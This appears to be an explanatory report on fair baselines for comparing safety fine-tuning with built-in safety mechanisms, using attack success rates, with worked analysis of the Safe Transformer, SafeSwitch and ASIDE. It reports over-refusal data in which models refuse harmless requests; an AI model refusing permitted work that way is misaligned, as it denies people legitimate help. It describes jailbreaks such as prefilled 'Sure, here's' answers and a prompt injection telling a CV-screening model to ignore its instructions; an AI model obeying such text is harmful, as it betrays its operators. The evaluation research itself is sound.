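# Fair baselines for comparing safety fine-tuning with architectural safety mechanisms by attack success rate

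## What is compared when a safety method is tested against baselines

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can give dangerous help, such as a recipe for a bomb or code for breaking into a computer. Developers guard against this mostly by training models on examples of harmful requests being refused. Some researchers instead change the model's structure by adding a component that detects harmful requests or blocks harmful answers. To test such an architectural safety mechanism, they usually send the same harmful requests to the new model and to one or more baselines, which are models without the mechanism, and compare attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests to which a model gives a harmful answer, so lower is safer. What researchers can conclude about the mechanism from a difference in ASR depends on how they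 made each model and what they counted as a success.

### How a model comes to refuse

A chat model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes all the stages for a family of models whose data and intermediate versions are public. These models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on another 100 billion chosen to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge. At this point, a model only continues text. Given an instruction, it may continue it as if it were the start of a document, as an example in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates.

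Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, mark where each request and answer begins and ends, and train the model on the pairs. The model still predicts the next token, but training counts only its errors on the answer, as Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas explain in *Position* (2025). Preference tuning often follows. Each example contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request, and training widens the gap between the probabilities the model assigns to them. For Olmo 3, the last step was reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs.

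Safety training is more a part of instruction and preference tuning than a separate stage. Developers can include harmful requests with refusals in the instruction data or the preference pairs, or leave them out. According to *TuCo* (2025), the tuning data for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma included safety data, whereas the makers of Mistral and Vicuna tuned those models only to follow instructions. A model with "instruct" or "chat" in its name may therefore have had no training in refusal.

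The difference between a pretrained model and its chat version can be large. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested both versions of Llama-2-7B on 330 harmful instructions. The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and the chat version to none. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%.

The rate of unsafe answers can rise as well as fall between those endpoints. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Olmo 3 7B at each stage on SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the instruction-tuned model 3.0% and the final instruct model 3.9%. On a different benchmark, AILuminate, the rates for the same three models were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Another variant, which went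 straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on a general mix of tasks, had a rate of 55.7% on SORRY-Bench, worse than the pretrained model. The other 61% of the pretrained model's answers on SORRY-Bench were not necessarily refusals, because unrelated text is also not counted as unsafe.

This makes "base model" an ambiguous term. Chan and colleagues use it for a model that has had only pretraining, as do Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) in *ASIDE*. Papers on safety mechanisms often use it for whatever model they started with. The base model of Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Transformer*, is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a base model. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, write "LLaMa-3.1-8B", which looks like the name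 of a pretrained model, but explain that all four of their base models had already been trained to follow instructions and align with human values. "Starting model" is a safer term for the unmodified model from which researchers make every other model in a comparison. The distinction matters because instruction tuning alone took Olmo 3 from 39.0% to 3.0%, so a mechanism added together with instruction tuning will look effective beside a pretrained model even if the mechanism does nothing.

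### Attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set the measure out formally. An attack begins with a harmful request P. The attacker may send it as it stands or disguise it, for instance by encoding the text or by adding an order to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". Such a disguise is a jailbreak. The model returns a response R. A judge J, which can be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model, then assigns 1 if the response meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not. Over n attacks,

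ASR = [J(R₁, P₁) + J(R₂, P₂) + … + J(Rₙ, Pₙ)] / n

In a hypothetical test, a model receives ten harmful requests, each once in plain form and once disguised, for a total of 20 attacks. It gives harmful answers to two of the plain requests and six of the disguised ones, so its ASR is 8/20, or 40%. Its ASR would have been 20% with only the plain requests and 60% with only the disguised ones. If a modified model gives one harmful answer to the same 20 attacks, its ASR is 5%. The drop from 40% to 5% is 35 percentage points, or 87.5% in relative terms, and papers report it either way.

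Terminology varies between papers. Qi and colleagues reserve "attack success rate" (ASR) for tests with an actual attack and use "harmfulness rate" for plain requests. Latif and colleagues write "unsafe rate", and Sun and colleagues report a "safety rate", for which higher is better. The criteria for success also vary, which distorts comparisons more. Han and colleagues sorted each response into refusal or compliance, and by that count their Llama starting model complied with 58.11% of SORRY-Bench requests. Latif and colleagues asked a judge whether the answer gave substantive help toward the harmful goal, and the pretrained Olmo model scored 39.0% on the same benchmark. These figures do not show that a pretrained Olmo is safer than a Llama with safety training, because an ASR is meaningful chiefly when compared with another ASR from the same test.

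A model can reach an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by refusing everything. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, therefore measure both ASR and over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both had an ASR of 0.4% on a set of translated harmful requests, but Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the matching harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%.

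Research on prompt injection also reports an "ASR", but it counts a different event. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The attack works because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Zverev and colleagues count an injection as successful when the output violates the instruction the model was supposed to follow.

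An injected instruction to approve a CV is not harmful in the way a request for a bomb recipe is, so there is no particular reason to expect even a model with excellent refusal training to refuse it. A model could also separate instructions from data perfectly and still explain bomb-making to any user who asked directly. A mechanism's ASR on prompt injections is therefore no evidence of how it would perform on harmful requests.

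### Safety through training data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on example requests paired with the answers it should give. Instruction tuning is SFT on a large scale. Researchers also apply SFT, with much less data, to models that already chat. Many of them use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen and learn a correction for selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 32,768 trainable numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

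SFT becomes safety fine-tuning when the examples include harmful requests with refusals or other safe answers. The data usually contains ordinary requests too, so that the model stays useful. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), for example, fine-tunes plain pretrained models on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Such data can be used to train either a standard model or one with a new safety component, so it is easy to confuse two explanations for a low ASR, better data and a better structure.

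### Mechanisms inside the model

An architectural safety mechanism changes the model's structure or its computation. The main designs are these:

- An internal safety switch is a value inside the network that selects between helping and refusing, as in the Safe Transformer of Feng and colleagues.
- Safety experts are extra copies of some of the network's layers that specialise in harmful requests, with a router that sends each input to them or to the original layers. UpSafe°C works this way.
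- Separate embeddings give a word one numerical representation when it belongs to an instruction and another when it belongs to data. This is ASIDE's defence against prompt injection.
- A probe with a refusal module is a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as its input and, when it detects danger, turns on a component that pushes the output toward refusal.

SafeSwitch, the system of Han and colleagues, is an example of the probe design. It has two probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful and the other the probability that the model will comply, and the system multiplies the two:

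p(unsafe) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

The refusal module triggers only when the product of the two probe outputs is above 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.7 trigger it because their product is 0.63. If the second output is instead 0.3, because the model is probably going to refuse anyway, the product is 0.27 and the module does not trigger.

That module acts on the model's last step. Normally the output layer, or head, multiplies the final internal state by a matrix T to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The refusal head is a second matrix, T_R, of the same size. Turning it on replaces T with T + T_R, which raises the scores of tokens typical of refusals. To train T_R, Han and colleagues had GPT-4 write refusals, with explanations, to harmful requests. They let the model produce three tokens before applying the probes, because compliance is easier to predict once an answer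 has begun. Training updates less than 6% of the original model's parameters.

A filter outside the model is a separate classifier that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. Because it doesn't change the model's own computation, it can be added to any model in a comparison. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) includes starting models and fine-tuned models, each with and without such a filter. Developers rarely choose just one safeguard. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less harm.

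The distinction between internal and external safety mechanisms is disputable. Feng and colleagues classify SafeSwitch's probe as external because someone could bypass or remove it independently of the model. Yet the probe depends on the model's internal states, and its result directly changes the output layer, which no ordinary filter does.

### Three arms and the choice of reference

The usual comparison has three arms: the starting model, a fine-tuned copy of it, and the new method. Suppose their attack success rates in the invented test of 20 attacks are 40%, 30% and 5%. The new model then gave fewer harmful answers on this test. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of statement descriptive and distinguish it from an evaluative claim, such as that one system is safer than another. "The mechanism works" is an evaluative claim and also a causal one.

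The 25 points between the fine-tuned copy and the new method could have several causes. Perhaps the copy trained only on ordinary requests with helpful answers, which makes it a helpful-only baseline, while the new method also learned from thousands of harmful requests. The gap then mixes the effect of the extra data with the effect of the mechanism. To separate them, researchers need a full-data baseline: the starting model fine-tuned, without the mechanism, on all the safety and helpful data that the new method used. If this baseline also scores 5%, the mechanism has added nothing to safety on this test. If it scores 20%, then 10 of the 25 points go with the data and 15 remain for the mechanism and whatever training procedure came with it. (With 20 attacks, a single answer is worth 5 points, so a real test would need far more of them.)

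The results for SafeSwitch show how much hangs on the reference. Han and colleagues compared it with the starting model, with a version whose refusal head was always on, and with a system prompt urging safety. For Llama-3.1-8B they found:

| Arm | SORRY-Bench, harmful requests answered (%) | TrustLLM, harmful requests answered (%) | Score on harmless requests that look harmful (higher is better) |
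|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.11 | 19.19 | 73.50 |
| Safety prompt | 49.44 | 10.42 | 63.50 |
| Refusal head always on | 2.33 | 4.48 | 36.50 |
| SafeSwitch | 6.56 | 7.57 | 62.50 |

SafeSwitch has a much lower ASR than the starting model. The always-on version has the same refusal head, trained the same way, and lacks only the probes that decide when to use it. Adding the probes makes the ASR slightly worse but recovers most of what the always-on head loses on harmless requests (last column).

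A further experiment changed only the refusal head's training data. The head in the table was trained on refusals to requests from both SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM. When it was trained on refusals to TrustLLM requests alone, the rate on SORRY-Bench was 29.56% instead of 6.56%. This 23-point difference is larger than many of the gaps that papers attribute to a mechanism. Han and colleagues did not test ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model on the same refusals, so their comparison does not show whether SafeSwitch does better than safety fine-tuning on equal data.

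The right baseline depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Someone deciding whether to replace a deployed model with a new one can reasonably compare the two as they are, even if their training data differed, provided the test also covers harmless requests. A researcher who claims that the new model's architecture makes it safer needs a baseline that was trained on the same data and lacks only that architectural feature.

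## What each baseline can show, worked through on the Safe Transformer

Feng and colleagues published the Safe Transformer in March 2026 and compared the usual three arms. The overall ASR across their attacks was 24.13% for the starting model, 16.59% for a fine-tuned copy and 2.15% for the Safe Transformer. In the abstract, they say it beats "safety fine-tuning baselines", but according to the appendix, the fine-tuned copy was trained on no harmful requests and no refusals. The paper gives enough detail to work out what the three figures can show and which additional arms would show more.

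### How the safety bit works

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state for every token. Feng and colleagues split the stack of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at mid-depth and inserted an information bottleneck, a narrow channel that can carry only a few bits, between the lower and upper layers. A prompt then goes through the following steps:

1. The lower layers turn the prompt into internal states, just as they do in the starting model.
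2. An added encoder processes these states. In the model's own layers a token can draw only on the tokens before it, but the encoder works in both directions.
3. A small network turns the encoder's output into numbers called logits. If the safety logit is above zero, the safety bit is 1, for "safe". Otherwise it is 0.
4. A second small network converts the safety bit and some further bits into a form the model can use, and an added attention layer combines the result with the states from the lower layers.
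5. The upper layers write the answer. They have learned to help when the bit is 1 and to refuse when it is 0.

The further bits are "unsupervised": no label determines what they represent. The system draws them at random when the model generates an answer. Feng and colleagues held the safety bit at 1 and drew the further bits ten times. A request for health tips got nine different answers, while a question about the capital of France got the same answer every time. These bits seem to affect little besides wording.

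Each prompt token has its own safety logit, so the system needs a rule for reducing them to one bit. It can use the last token's logit or the average of all the logits. If a four-token prompt had logits of 6, 4, 2 and −3, the last-token rule would set the bit to 0 and the model would refuse, whereas the average, 2.25, would set it to 1 and the model would answer. The choice hardly affected the overall ASR, which was 2.19% with the last token and 2.15% with the average.

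In automatic mode the encoder sets the bit, and in manual mode an operator sets it instead. When the operator set the bit to 0, the model refused every prompt in XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts. With the bit at 1, it refused 39.0% of the unsafe prompts, close to the starting model's 42.0%. Retraining the upper layers therefore did not make the model more cautious when the bit was 1, so the improvement in safety must come almost entirely from the encoder setting the bit to 0 at the right times.

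Training has two stages. Stage 1 trains the encoder and the network behind the logits as a classifier, while the starting model stays frozen. It uses 36,000 prompts without answers. Half are ordinary instructions from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset. The other half come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and Feng and colleagues labelled a prompt unsafe if it had drawn at least one unsafe answer. On prompts held back from training, the safety logit averaged about +17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones, with almost no overlap.

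Stage 2 trains the upper layers to answer or refuse according to the bit. It uses each of 9,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca-GPT4 twice, once with the bit at 1 and a helpful answer, and once with the bit at 0 and a refusal drawn from twelve templates, such as "I must decline this request." Even a harmless question about the benefits of data visualization tools is paired with a refusal when the bit is 0. Because the prompt is the same in both cases, the model can get both responses right only by following the bit. The encoder stays frozen in this stage, and the upper layers learn through rank-8 LoRA adapters on their attention matrices.

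Stage 1 uses harmful prompts without answers, and Stage 2 uses refusals without harmful prompts, so neither stage pairs a harmful request with a refusal. The bit connects the two only when the finished model is in use.

### What each arm learned from

| Training added to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Starting model | SFT baseline | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with the label "unsafe" | 0 | 0 | 18,000 |
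| Ordinary prompts with the label "safe" | 0 | 0 | 18,000 |
| Ordinary prompts with helpful answers | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| The same ordinary prompts with refusals | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Bottleneck | No | No | Yes |
| Overall ASR | 24.13% | 16.59% | 2.15% |

All three arms also have the safety training that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct received before its release. The zeros in the starting model's column mean only that Feng and colleagues added nothing to that model.

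Safe Transformer argues that its SFT baseline is fair because it shares the helpful answers, the LoRA settings and the ten passes through the data with Stage 2. The appendix gives the baseline's purpose as isolating the effect of the bottleneck and describes its data as "identical" to Stage 2's. But the configuration printed just below lists only the helpful half, 9,000 of the 18,000 examples, which makes it a helpful-only baseline in this report's terms.

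The baseline is useful for a narrower purpose that the appendix also mentions, separating the effect of the architecture from that of fine-tuning on helpful data. Training only on ordinary requests and helpful answers lowered the ASR by 7.54 points, from 24.13% to 16.59%. Without this baseline, a reader could easily credit the bottleneck with the whole 21.98-point difference between the starting model and the Safe Transformer.

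That leaves a gap of 14.44 points between the SFT baseline and the Safe Transformer, which the paper also correctly calculates as an 87% relative reduction. But unlike the baseline, the Safe Transformer has the bottleneck, was trained on 18,000 harmful prompts, and was trained to refuse. It was also trained on more examples over ten passes through the data, 540,000 compared with the baseline's 90,000, although two thirds of the 540,000 were used to train only the classifier. The gap alone doesn't show how much each of these differences contributed. The data could plausibly account for most of it. In SafeSwitch, changing only the refusal head's training data moved the result on one benchmark by 23 points.

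### Why the refusals cannot simply join the baseline

Fine-tuning the baseline on all 18,000 Stage 2 examples would not solve the problem, because the baseline has no bit. Its training data would include the question about data visualization once with an explanation and once with a refusal, and nothing in the input would indicate which answer to give.

SFT rewards a model for assigning a high probability to the answers in its training data. Let p be the probability of the helpful answer and 1 − p that of a refusal. If both occur equally often, the training loss for the pair is

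loss = −log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = ½. The best the model can do is to treat every ordinary request as a coin toss. In practice the outcome might be even worse. Eleven of the twelve refusal templates begin with "I", so that word would get a probability of about 11/24, or 46%, as the first word of an answer, while helpful answers begin in many different ways. Feng and colleagues generate text by always choosing the most probable next token. A model trained on these contradictory pairs would often choose "I" and carry on into a refusal. It would have an excellent ASR and be useless.

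There was a good reason to leave the Stage 2 refusals out of the baseline, but it doesn't justify leaving out all refusals, because ordinary SFT can learn opposite answers to the same prompt if something in the text tells the cases apart. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*. They had the model write three answers to each of about 11,000 English safety prompts: a safe and constructive one, an unfiltered one and a refusal. They gave each type of answer its own random string in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a user's request. Then they mixed all the examples and fine-tuned the model on them with the standard loss. Whoever runs the model can choose its behaviour by inserting the right string, and Si and colleagues suggest that a moderation system could insert the refusal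 string whenever it flags a prompt.

The same method would let an ordinary model use every Stage 2 example. One string would replace a bit of 1, another would replace a bit of 0, and the Stage 1 classifier would choose between them. If this arm had the same ASR as the Safe Transformer, the bottleneck would be no better as a switch than the two strings.

A variant, *Refusal Tokens* (2024), puts the marker in the answer instead. Every training answer starts with one special token if it is a refusal and another if it is a normal response. The fine-tuned model then predicts the marker, and the user can set how probable the refusal marker must be before the system emits it. This requires training data that shows which requests deserve a refusal, and the rest of the answer may not match the marker. The Safe Transformer always refused at bit 0, which may be an advantage here, but testing that would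 require a direct comparison.

### The full-data baseline

A simpler baseline avoids the contradiction by pairing refusals only with harmful prompts. For the Safe Transformer, a full-data baseline would train on the 18,000 harmful prompts from Stage 1, each paired with a refusal from the twelve templates, and on the 9,000 ordinary prompts with their helpful answers. Its ASR minus the Safe Transformer's 2.15% would measure what the bottleneck and its two-stage training add when both models have the same information.

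The match would not be exact, because the baseline would train on harmful requests paired with refusals, which the Safe Transformer never saw in that form. This might favour the baseline, but anyone training a model without a bottleneck would naturally pair the data this way. Training on twice as many refusals as helpful answers could also make the model refuse too readily. Adding helpful answers to the other ordinary prompts in Stage 1 would even out the numbers.

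In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) ran a comparison of this kind for a different built-in classifier. They added a special token at the start of the input, whose output labels the request harmful or harmless. The model repeats the classification as it writes its answer. If the label changes to harmful and stays there for a few steps, the system inserts the opening words of a refusal, and the model continues with an explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 29,600 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals, and trained a plain SFT model on the same examples.

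For plain requests from AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful prompts, the ASR was 1.15% with SFT and 0.19% with the classifier, or about six successful prompts versus one. Once the baseline had the safety data, very little was left for the mechanism to improve. The gap was much larger when the attacker supplied the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is". The ASR was then 92.7% with SFT and 0.4% with the classifier.

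The match was imperfect here too, because the classifier model had also trained for three epochs on Wikipedia text with automatic harm labels, a phase that the description of the SFT baseline does not mention. Removing that phase raised the ASR only slightly, so it cannot explain the 92-point gap. The experiment is good evidence that a built-in classifier can provide protection against prefilled answers that plain SFT on equal data cannot. It also suggests that the missing result for the Safe Transformer is hard to guess, because a full-data baseline might close nearly all of the 14.44-point gap on one kind of attack and almost none of it on another.

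### The same classifier outside the model

Even a clear win over the full-data baseline would not show whether the classifier has to be inside the model. A control for this would run the Stage 1 encoder on the lower-layer states of an unmodified Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When the bit is 0, the system would return a fixed sentence such as "I cannot help with that". When the bit is 1, the unmodified model would answer normally.

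Stage 1 freezes the starting model, and Stage 2 changes neither the lower layers nor the encoder. The outside classifier and the Safe Transformer would therefore flag exactly the same prompts. Let m be the share of attacks that the classifier mistakes for safe prompts. Among those, let h(in) be the share to which the Safe Transformer gives a harmful answer, and h(out) the same share for the starting model. If a bit of 0 always leads to a refusal, as it did on XSTest, then

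ASR inside = m × h(in)

ASR outside = m × h(out)

and the benefit of building the classifier in is m × (h(out) − h(in)). To take invented values, suppose 5% of attacks get past the classifier and the Safe Transformer gives harmful answers to 43% of them. That yields its ASR of 2.15%. If the starting model gave harmful answers to 50% of the same attacks, the outside version would have an ASR of 2.5%, only 0.35 points worse.

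The manual-mode results suggest that the real difference would be small, since the starting model refused slightly more of XSTest's unsafe prompts than the Safe Transformer did with the bit at 1. Feng and colleagues did not run the outside arm, and attacks that fool the classifier may not resemble XSTest, but the outside arm would probably have about the same ASR as the Safe Transformer. It would also leave the starting model's general ability intact on every prompt it let through, whereas the bottleneck made the model worse at arithmetic, among other things.

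Classifiers of this kind are practical even for small models. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trains probes on the internal states of Llama 3.2 models, and its best probe on the 1B model, the size the Safe Transformer uses, had an F1 score of 84.26. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that get flagged, and 100 is perfect. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports 82.7 on the BeaverTails safety dataset for a 12.6-million-parameter classifier attached to Llama-3.1-8B. WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter safety model, scored 84.4 on the same data.

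A filter with no access to the model's internal states can also cut the ASR sharply. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests one in front of an unchanged model. Without the filter, the model answered 349 of AdvBench's 520 requests (67%). The filter blocked 517 of the 520, so at most three (0.6%) could get an answer. It also blocked 24 of XSTest's safe prompts. AdvBench's requests are blunt, and disguised ones would presumably get past the filter more often. But a reader who saw only the drop from 67% to under 1% might well attribute it to a new architecture.

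*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) does include an outside arm. It compares CC-Delta, which intervenes in a model's internal states through a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks those states into many separate features), with OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter, on the unmodified model. The filter raised the safety score by 0.15 to 0.28 when it checked prompts and by 0.10 to 0.23 when it checked answers. CC-Delta could reach higher safety levels while the model stayed about as useful. This is the right comparison for someone choosing between the two products, but it cannot isolate the value of working inside the model, because OpenAI developed its filter separately and with its own data. The Stage 1 classifier would be a much cleaner control, since both arms would use the same classifier.

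Some arguments for building a classifier into the model are unrelated to ASR. Feng and colleagues object that someone can remove an external probe. But they acknowledge that anyone with access to the Safe Transformer's internals can set the bit to 1, and someone with only a chat window can do neither. Li and Kim consider stopping the model and printing a fixed refusal, but reject this because it may block too many harmless requests and gives the user no reason. The first objection does not apply to the control described here, which would refuse the same prompts as the Safe Transformer. The second is fair in some cases. When Han and colleagues added SafeSwitch to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of refusals that came with an explanation and constructive suggestions rose from 33% to 70%. But the Safe Transformer learned to refuse from twelve templates that explain nothing, so replacing its refusals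 with a fixed sentence would lose very little.

### Data and architecture in one table

The table arranges the arms by added training data (rows) and architecture (columns). A dash marks a combination that would be pointless or impossible.

| Added data | No safety mechanism | Stage 1 classifier outside the model | Bottleneck inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model: 24.13% | – | – |
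| Helpful answers only | SFT baseline: 16.59% | – | Bottleneck without a trained classifier: no result |
| Stage 1 prompts only | – | Classifier in front of the starting model: no result | – |
| Helpful answers, harmful prompts and refusals | Full-data baseline: no result | Classifier in front of the SFT baseline: no result | Safe Transformer: 2.15% |

The published comparison is between the SFT baseline and the Safe Transformer, which differ in both data and architecture. Comparing systems within a row of the table keeps the data constant. In the bottom row, the full-data baseline's attack success rate minus the Safe Transformer's gives the effect of the mechanism, and the outside classifier's rate minus the Safe Transformer's gives the effect of moving the classifier inside the model. Comparing systems within a column shows the effect of the data on a given architecture. In the first column,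 the SFT baseline's rate minus the full-data baseline's gives the effect of adding safety data to an ordinary model.

Suppose the full-data baseline had an ASR of 6%. The data would then account for 10.59 of the 14.44 points, and the mechanism for the other 3.85.

This split depends on the order of adding the parts. If the model got the bottleneck first and the safety data afterwards, the bottleneck would initially train only on helpful answers. It would have no chance to learn what a harmful prompt is, so the model's ASR would probably be close to the SFT baseline's 16.59%. In that order, the mechanism would contribute about nothing and the data about 14.44 points, whereas adding the data first gave the mechanism 3.85 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A safety switch is almost bound to interact with safety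 data, because it has to learn when to switch. The bottleneck's share of the improvement is therefore meaningful only for a specified set of training data. For most purposes the bottom row is the relevant one, since nobody would deploy a safety classifier that had never seen a harmful request.

### Explaining a gain and choosing a model

Which missing arm matters most depends on whether the reader wants an explanation or a decision. To explain a gain, researchers should match everything except the mechanism. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists the failure to identify where a gain comes from among four bad habits of machine-learning papers. Authors make several changes at once and report the total improvement. Readers then assume that every change was necessary, when sometimes a single one produced the whole gain. Lipton and Steinhardt want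 authors to ask "what worked?" and "why?" as well as how well. The answers guide future research. If the Safe Transformer's low ASR comes from 18,000 harmful prompts, the next team should collect more and better prompts. If it comes from the bottleneck, the next team should try bottlenecks in larger models and accept some loss of ability while they work out how to reduce it.

Before transformers, the LSTM, a network design from 1997, seemed to have fallen well behind newer designs for language modelling. On a standard collection of text, an LSTM with 24 million parameters had a published perplexity of 78.4, and a recurrent highway network of the same size had 65.4. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave both designs the same automated search for good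 training settings. The LSTM reached 58.3 and the highway network 62.2, which reversed their order. Melis and colleagues suspect that the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which they call nearly unavoidable when people develop a new model. Safety researchers are in the same position, since they may adjust a new mechanism for months and run the baseline once.

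Using identical settings in both arms, as Feng and colleagues did with LoRA, does not fix this. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) point out in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the best settings for one optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights, may be poor for another. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers made pretraining 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Compared with a well-tuned baseline, they made it only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

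Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found the same thing for LoRA itself. They compared plain LoRA with nine variants intended to improve on it, searching for good settings for each. The best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, could differ by a factor of ten between methods. With suitable rates, all ten methods performed within 1–2% of each other. Of the 64 earlier papers they examined, 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. A full-data baseline for the Safe Transformer should therefore get its own search for good settings, considering over-refusal as well as ASR, and the Safe Transformer should get a search of equal size.

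Poor tuning can also hurt the new method's results. Sparse autoencoders had performed poorly against simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used a better procedure to choose and label the features, which brought the autoencoders close to the benchmark's LoRA result. A mechanism that loses to a baseline may deserve another try with better tuning before researchers reject it.

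Someone choosing a model to deploy gets the whole system, so the best comparison for them is with the strongest alternative available for the same money and delay, at a tolerable rate of over-refusal. A matched baseline can be artificially weak, because developers aren't limited to 9,000 helpful answers and twelve stock refusals. They can buy better data, add preference tuning or put a filter in front of the model.

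Li and Kim's results include such an alternative, a model trained with SFT followed by preference tuning on an additional dataset. Preference tuning lowered the ASR for prefilled answers on AdvBench from 92.7% to 12.12%, compared with 0.4% for their classifier. On DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested scenarios, preference tuning did slightly better than the classifier, with an ASR of 0% compared with 2.0%. The extra data makes this model unsuitable for explaining what the classifier does, but comparing against it is more informative than comparing against plain SFT for someone deciding whether to adopt the classifier.

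Lipton and Steinhardt concede much of the practical view. They write that ablation, or removing one component at a time, is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require too much computation. Their example is the ImageNet image classification paper that introduced several techniques without ablations. Some of the techniques later turned out to be unnecessary, but the results were so strong and the experiments so expensive that delaying the paper for ablations may not have been worthwhile. Practical usefulness does not excuse weak baselines, however. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite a 2009 review of information retrieval, in which paper after paper beat the same weak baselines with little cumulative improvement.

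A mechanism can meet one standard and fail the other. A bottleneck might beat a full-data baseline by four points and still lose to a lightweight external filter, in which case it has a real effect but nobody should deploy it. Or it might add nothing beyond SFT on the same data, even though the finished model is the safest of its size that a developer could download.

Feng and colleagues' SFT baseline does not meet either standard. It lacks the safety data needed to explain the gain, and it is not a realistic alternative, because no one who wanted a safer model would fine-tune it only on helpful answers. Their results still show that the Safe Transformer gives far fewer harmful answers on these attacks than the model it started from. The outside classifier would be the easiest missing baseline to add, because Stage 1 has already trained it and the test requires only the starting model, a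 fixed refusal and the same attack prompts.

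## Experiments that give every model the same training data

The Safe Transformer was trained on 18,000 harmful prompts that its fine-tuned baseline never saw. Other researchers have avoided this problem by training every model in a comparison on the same examples. Zverev and colleagues used only ordinary instructions to train the models in their study of ASIDE, a defence against prompt injection, and Sun and colleagues used a small safety dataset for UpSafe°C. When the data is the same, a difference in ASR must have another cause, but not necessarily the architecture. The models can still differ in how many weights are trained, how well the training settings suit them and the order of their training examples. With only a few runs, part of the difference may also be due to chance.

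### A rotation for data tokens

A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In a standard model, the word "transfer" has the same embedding in a user's request as in an email that the user wants summarised. ASIDE keeps the standard embedding for instructions and rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. In practice it takes the numbers in pairs, swaps each pair and changes one sign:

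(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

The rotation turns an embedding that starts with (3, 1) into one that starts with (−1, 3). The two pairs have the same length, and they are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no trainable parameters. Zverev and colleagues tried eight angles on Qwen3 8B, and 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate. An email program, for example, would label the user's request as an instruction and the contents of the inbox as data. An attacker can write anything in an email but cannot change its label.

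The experiment used six plain pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each was trained as a standard model, an ASIDE model and an ISE model. ISE is an earlier design that adds a learned vector to the embeddings, whereas ASIDE rotates them. All three trained on the same 51,800 examples from a cleaned-up version of Alpaca, a set of ordinary tasks with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The examples contained no attacks and were not selected for safety.

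For each arm, Zverev and colleagues also tried the same 16 combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up (how gradually the learning rate rises at the start), and kept the one whose model best predicted held-out answers. Because they did not choose settings by ASR, the search could not favour whichever arm happened to resist the test attacks.

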